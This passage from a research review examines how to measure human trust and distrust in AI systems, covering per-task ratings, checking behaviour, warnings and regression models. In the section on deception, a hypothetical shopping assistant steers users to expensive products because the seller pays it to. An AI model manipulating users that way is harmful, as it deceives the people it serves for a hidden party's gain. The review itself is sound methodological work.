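Scharowski and colleagues use the idea of warranted distrust to argue for studying distrust in its own right. They say that lacking trust in a bad system may not be enough, and that people should actively distrust it. This is sensible advice, but it does not show that distrust needs a separate dimension, because a single scale can express it with lack of trust in the middle and distrust at the bottom. Warranted distrust is still a good reason to ask about distrust, which only 14% of studies on appropriate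 trust do, according to Peters and Scharlau.

### Matching distrust to the risk of deception or harm

Distrust could instead be a response to a different property of the system. A shopping assistant might find what people need nine times out of ten, but steer them to the most expensive version because the seller pays it to do so. Someone who knew this could correctly have high trust in its competence and high distrust of its honesty.

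The reason for distrust may even lie outside the system. Paaßen and colleagues imagine a health insurer that uses independently certified software to estimate people's risk of many illnesses, then raises their premiums or refuses coverage. A customer could reasonably distrust this arrangement even if the estimates were accurate, because the insurer makes more money when it overestimates the risk. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) likewise argues that people may distrust those responsible for an AI without distrusting the AI itself.

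Paaßen and colleagues call this attitude "healthy distrust". They mean a careful or negative stance, partly reasoned and partly emotional, that can be the right response to a particular way of using AI. If they are right, researchers would have to judge the customer's distrust against what the insurer does, such as how often it overcharges people, and not against the accuracy of the software.

Here the two scores can both be high and both be accurate. But a defender of one dimension can reply, as to Lewicki, that the scores concern different things. Jacovi and colleagues describe a credit-scoring system that exposes a loan officer to the risk that a borrower will not repay, and an applicant to the risk of losing a loan they deserve. These are two contracts for one system. Similarly, the insurer's customer could rate their trust in the estimates at 6 and their trust in the insurer's use of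 them at 2. Researchers need to ask both questions, but both can be about trust.

The Jian scale is poorly suited to measuring whether people suspect a system of deceiving them, because people also use its distrust items to report that a system is merely incompetent. Researchers who want to know whether such suspicions are accurate should ask about deception directly.

### Matching trust and distrust to different tasks

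Scharowski and colleagues favour trusting a system for some tasks and distrusting it for others. Their example is a chatbot that writes good poems but gives unreliable references. Someone who has seen only its poems has high trust and low distrust, and may rely on its references too much. Someone who has seen only its references has low trust and high distrust, and may stop using it for poems as well. A person who has seen both has high trust and high distrust, and uses it for poems while being wary of its references. They think this last state "seems to be the most preferable".

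The alternative is to ask for one trust rating per task. Suppose a chatbot translates sentences correctly 95% of the time but gives correct references only 55% of the time. Three hypothetical users estimate its accuracy on each task and give overall trust and distrust scores.

| | Estimate for translations | Estimate for references | Overall trust | Overall distrust | Average error in estimates |
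|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | 95% | 55% | 6 | 6 | 0 points |
| **Ben** | 55% | 95% | 6 | 6 | 40 points |
| **Carla** | 75% | 75% | 5 | 3 | 20 points |

Ana and Ben both have high trust and high distrust, but Ana is right about both tasks and Ben is wrong about both. Ben will check good translations and copy out bad references. Carla, who does not have high distrust, is better calibrated than Ben, so high trust with high distrust is not enough for good calibration. The difference between Ana and Ben appears in their estimates for each task but not in their overall scores.

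People's estimates of a system's accuracy put trust and trustworthiness in the same unit, so researchers can compare the estimates directly with how often the system is right. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses such estimates as an indirect measure of trust. They do not cover every important aspect of trust, because a person may think a system is 95% accurate and still consider that too low for a medical decision.

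The best state also depends on the system. If the chatbot were 95% accurate on both tasks, high trust and low distrust would be better than high levels of both. The best state can also change quickly. In 2023, Scharowski and Perrig suggested that people might trust ChatGPT to write an email but distrust it to write code. AI models have since become very good at programming, so someone who still felt that way would now trust it too little.

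Ratings by task also have a weakness, because people can divide almost any task further. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that chooses between two categories and is right half the time, no better than chance. An explanation then shows people which kinds of case it handles more reliably, so they can rely on it for those, although its overall accuracy is unchanged. A single rating of 50% for the whole task would not show whether people know this pattern. The chatbot's references might likewise be reliable for famous papers but not for obscure ones.

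Researchers therefore have to limit how finely they divide a system's tasks, and a short survey about a general-purpose chatbot may not have room to ask about even five. Researchers could then use overall trust and distrust scores to quickly find people whose opinion varies from task to task, and ask them a few more questions to learn which tasks they have in mind.

### Using a system and checking its work

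People can use a system heavily and still check its work often, so researchers should record use and checking separately. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students about getting help from AI and from human experts. The students trusted human teaching assistants more, but often avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. They relied more on AI, even though they knew it made mistakes, because it was always available and nobody would judge them. One student, who used AI more than they thought they should, said, "I can check it privately." Eight interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they show why heavy use is poor evidence of trust.

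Peters and Scharlau associate simultaneous high trust and high distrust with using a system while checking it. However, a single expectation about how often the system fails can also lead people to use it and check it.

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to summarise a long file. A correct summary saves £200 worth of time, checking a summary costs £30, and an invented citation that reaches the court costs £4,000. Assume that checking always reveals an invented citation, and that the lawyer then throws the summary away. If p is the probability that the summary contains an invented citation, the lawyer can expect the following results.

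| Choice | Expected gain | Gain if p is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| **Use without checking** | 200(1 − p) − 4,000p | −£10 |
| **Use and check** | 200(1 − p) − 30 | £160 |
| **Do not use** | 0 | £0 |

The lawyer should use the chatbot without checking it only if p is below 0.75%, and avoid using it only if p is above 85%. In between, the lawyer should use it and check it. The lawyer needs only one belief about the chatbot, along with some idea of the costs, to decide to use it heavily and check it heavily.

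The one-dimension and two-dimension views make different predictions about people who trust and distrust a system at once. The next table assumes that everyone has the same task and the same costs.

| Behaviour | One-dimension view | Two-dimension view |
|---|---|---|
| **Use without checking** | High trust | High trust, low distrust |
| **Use and check** | Middling trust | High trust, high distrust |
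| **Do not use** | Low trust | Low trust, with or without distrust |

Researchers could compare users who check a system's output with users who don't. A single scale may be enough to explain the difference if those who check trust the system less, but not if they trust it just as much and distrust it more. Both groups have to face the same consequences of an error, because a person with more to lose will check more often, whatever their opinion of the system. Rules also affect checking, since a law firm may require its lawyers to check every citation.

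### Does encouraging distrust help?

Paaßen and colleagues argue that some distrust improves the way people use AI. For example, someone who oversees an AI system can step in only if they expect it to fail sometimes. They cite research by Schul and others in which distrustful people did better than trusting people in unusual situations, where routine strategies work less well. They also cite the psychologist Ruth Mayo's warning that distrust makes people reject correct as well as false information.

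Paaßen and colleagues accept that distrust will lead people to leave useful systems unused, but think the delay in adoption is often worthwhile, given past cases of discrimination, surveillance and data theft involving AI. They consider distrust healthy only if it rests on something else that the person has reason to trust. A doctor with long experience of a disease can use that experience to question an AI's diagnosis, while a patient may have nothing comparable. Even people with good reasons for distrust may be unable to act on them if an employer or a welfare office requires them to use the system.

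Peters and Scharlau tested whether people make better use of AI advice if they are wary of it. Across four experiments, 131 people sorted images into two categories, such as real photographs and AI-generated pictures. They did this first alone and then, on another day, with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, but its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% before returning to 90%. All participants read beforehand that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. One group also read that human intuition helps to spot errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to use the advice.

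| | Neutral instructions | Instructions to stay cautious |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted correct advice** | 85.9% | 85.1% |
| **Accepted wrong advice** | 46.0% | 44.2% |

The cautious instructions barely changed how often people accepted advice. Peters and Scharlau also compared each person's performance with and without advice. The cautious group benefited slightly less from correct advice, and wrong advice harmed both groups' performance about equally.

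This is evidence against the instructions, but weaker evidence about distrust itself, because the instructions did not clearly change how much people trusted or distrusted the advice. The participants also had little of the experience that Paaßen and colleagues consider necessary. Some were sorting abstract shapes by rules they had only just tried to learn.

The correlations between people's ratings and their performance are more informative. Wrong advice harmed people less if they reported more distrust (a correlation of 0.32 with the change in performance), but correct advice also helped them less (−0.26). Trust showed the opposite pattern (−0.39 and 0.38), so the two look much like opposite ends of one scale. Distrustful people seem to have relied less on all advice, instead of choosing better when to rely on it. Healthy distrust should reduce the harm from wrong advice without reducing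 the benefit from correct advice.

Knowing people's distrust as well as their trust may not have helped predict how often they accepted advice. Acceptance correlated at 0.37 with trust and at −0.26 with distrust. Peters and Scharlau call the correlation between trust and distrust strong, but do not give a figure. If it was −0.70, as on the Jian scale, trust alone would account for the correlation between distrust and acceptance, since 0.37 × −0.70 is −0.26. But the experiment is not a fair test of the two-dimension view, because it measured each attitude with a single question, and the researchers suspect that some people answered the distrust question by reversing their answer about trust.

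The accuracy of the advice changed during the experiment, so the ratings also give a rough version of Jacovi and colleagues' test. According to the results section, trust fell and distrust rose once accuracy dropped well below 75% (the article's abstract reverses these directions). When accuracy recovered, people performed as well as before, but their ratings did not return to their earlier levels. The lasting distrust was not necessarily a mistake, since anyone who has watched a system fail has reason to think it may fail again.

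Peters and colleagues looked for signs of distrust that do not depend on what people report. In their main experiment, 51 students saw pairs of shapes with correct or incorrect labels, while the researchers estimated how they divided their visual attention. Wrong labels did not attract more attention than correct ones, as they might have if the students distrusted them, even without realising it. Wrong labels did reduce the total attention the students had available, with no sign that this helped them judge the labels. The researchers conclude that visual attention has limited potential as an indicator of healthy distrust.

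Warnings have worked somewhat better in other experiments. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports one in which people classified samples of dark and light cells. A simulated AI gave the wrong recommendation whenever 60% of the cells were dark.

| Errors on samples with 60% dark cells | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| **AI support, with a warning about errors** | 32% | 15% |
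| **AI support, no warning** | 35% | 24% |
| **No AI support** | 4% | 6% |

The warning hardly reduced errors in the first phase but reduced them more in the second. Even then, people with a warning made more than twice as many errors as people who had never had the AI's help. Timing may also matter. Peters and Scharlau cite one experiment in which a disclaimer shown before people used a chatbot did not change their attitudes, and another in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance. None of these behavioural results can show whether a warning works by lowering trust or by raising distrust.

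Improving reliance by other means is also hard. Among the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that the intervention improved appropriate reliance, five found that it made reliance worse, and six found no explicit effect.

### Choices for a study, and results to recheck

A separate distrust score is most likely to change a study's conclusions when people use the system for several tasks, when some users are new to it, or when the researchers want to explain why people check its output. It also matters when participants receive information about both the system's strengths and its weaknesses, as they do in many explanations. A single score combining trust and distrust is usually adequate for comparing a good system with a bad one on the same task.

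To find out what each attitude contributes, researchers can enter the trust score (T), the distrust score (D) and their product in a regression:

outcome = b₀ + b₁T + b₂D + b₃TD

It helps to first subtract 4, the midpoint of the scale, from both scores, so that b₁ is the effect of trust for someone with middling distrust and b₂ is the effect of distrust for someone with middling trust. The interaction, b₃, shows whether the effect of one attitude depends on the level of the other. Researchers who use the total score implicitly assume that b₂ is −5/7 times b₁ and that b₃ is zero. They can test these assumptions by comparing the two models.

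Suppose people check 40 − 5T + 10D + 2TD percent of outputs, where T and D are their trust and distrust scores, both measured from the midpoint.

| Original trust score | Original distrust score | Total score | Outputs checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 6.0 | 2% |
| 6 | 6 | 4.3 | 58% |
| 2 | 2 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 2 | 6 | 2.0 | 62% |

The total falls steadily down the table, but checking rises, falls and rises again. A regression of checking on the total would show that people with lower scores check more, but it would not show the difference between the two middle groups.

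Such a regression needs a large sample. If trust and distrust correlate at −0.70, researchers need about twice as many people to estimate each one's effect as precisely as they could if the two were uncorrelated. The interaction is even harder to estimate, because it depends heavily on people who score similarly on both. If 5% of 200 participants score high on both, there are only ten such people in the sample.

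A curved relationship on a single scale can also look like an interaction. If distrust is nearly the reverse of trust, the product TD is nearly −T², so it will capture any curve in the effect of trust. The one-dimension view predicts such a curve for checking, since people with high trust see no need to check and people with low trust don't use the system. Researchers should add the squares of both scores, as in the polynomial regression described earlier, before they interpret an interaction as evidence for two dimensions.

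Whichever model they use, researchers should ask about each task separately. They could ask people how many of ten references they expect to be correct and how likely the system is to mislead them. They could then record whether each output was correct, whether the person used it and whether they checked it. Peters and colleagues' experiment included a useful option for measuring hesitation. In a quarter of the trials, participants could ask to see the images again later instead of deciding straight away.

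Some published findings based on total scores should be rechecked. The most urgent are reports that explanations or warnings had no effect, because trust and distrust may both have risen and cancelled out in the total. Findings of middling trust in general-purpose chatbots also need checking, since the participants could have been newcomers, people with mixed experiences or both. Researchers who kept the answers to the 12 items can score trust and distrust separately without recruiting anyone new. Separate scores will not show which tasks people had in mind, and they cannot be calculated for studies that used McGrath and colleagues' three-item version, which has no distrust items.
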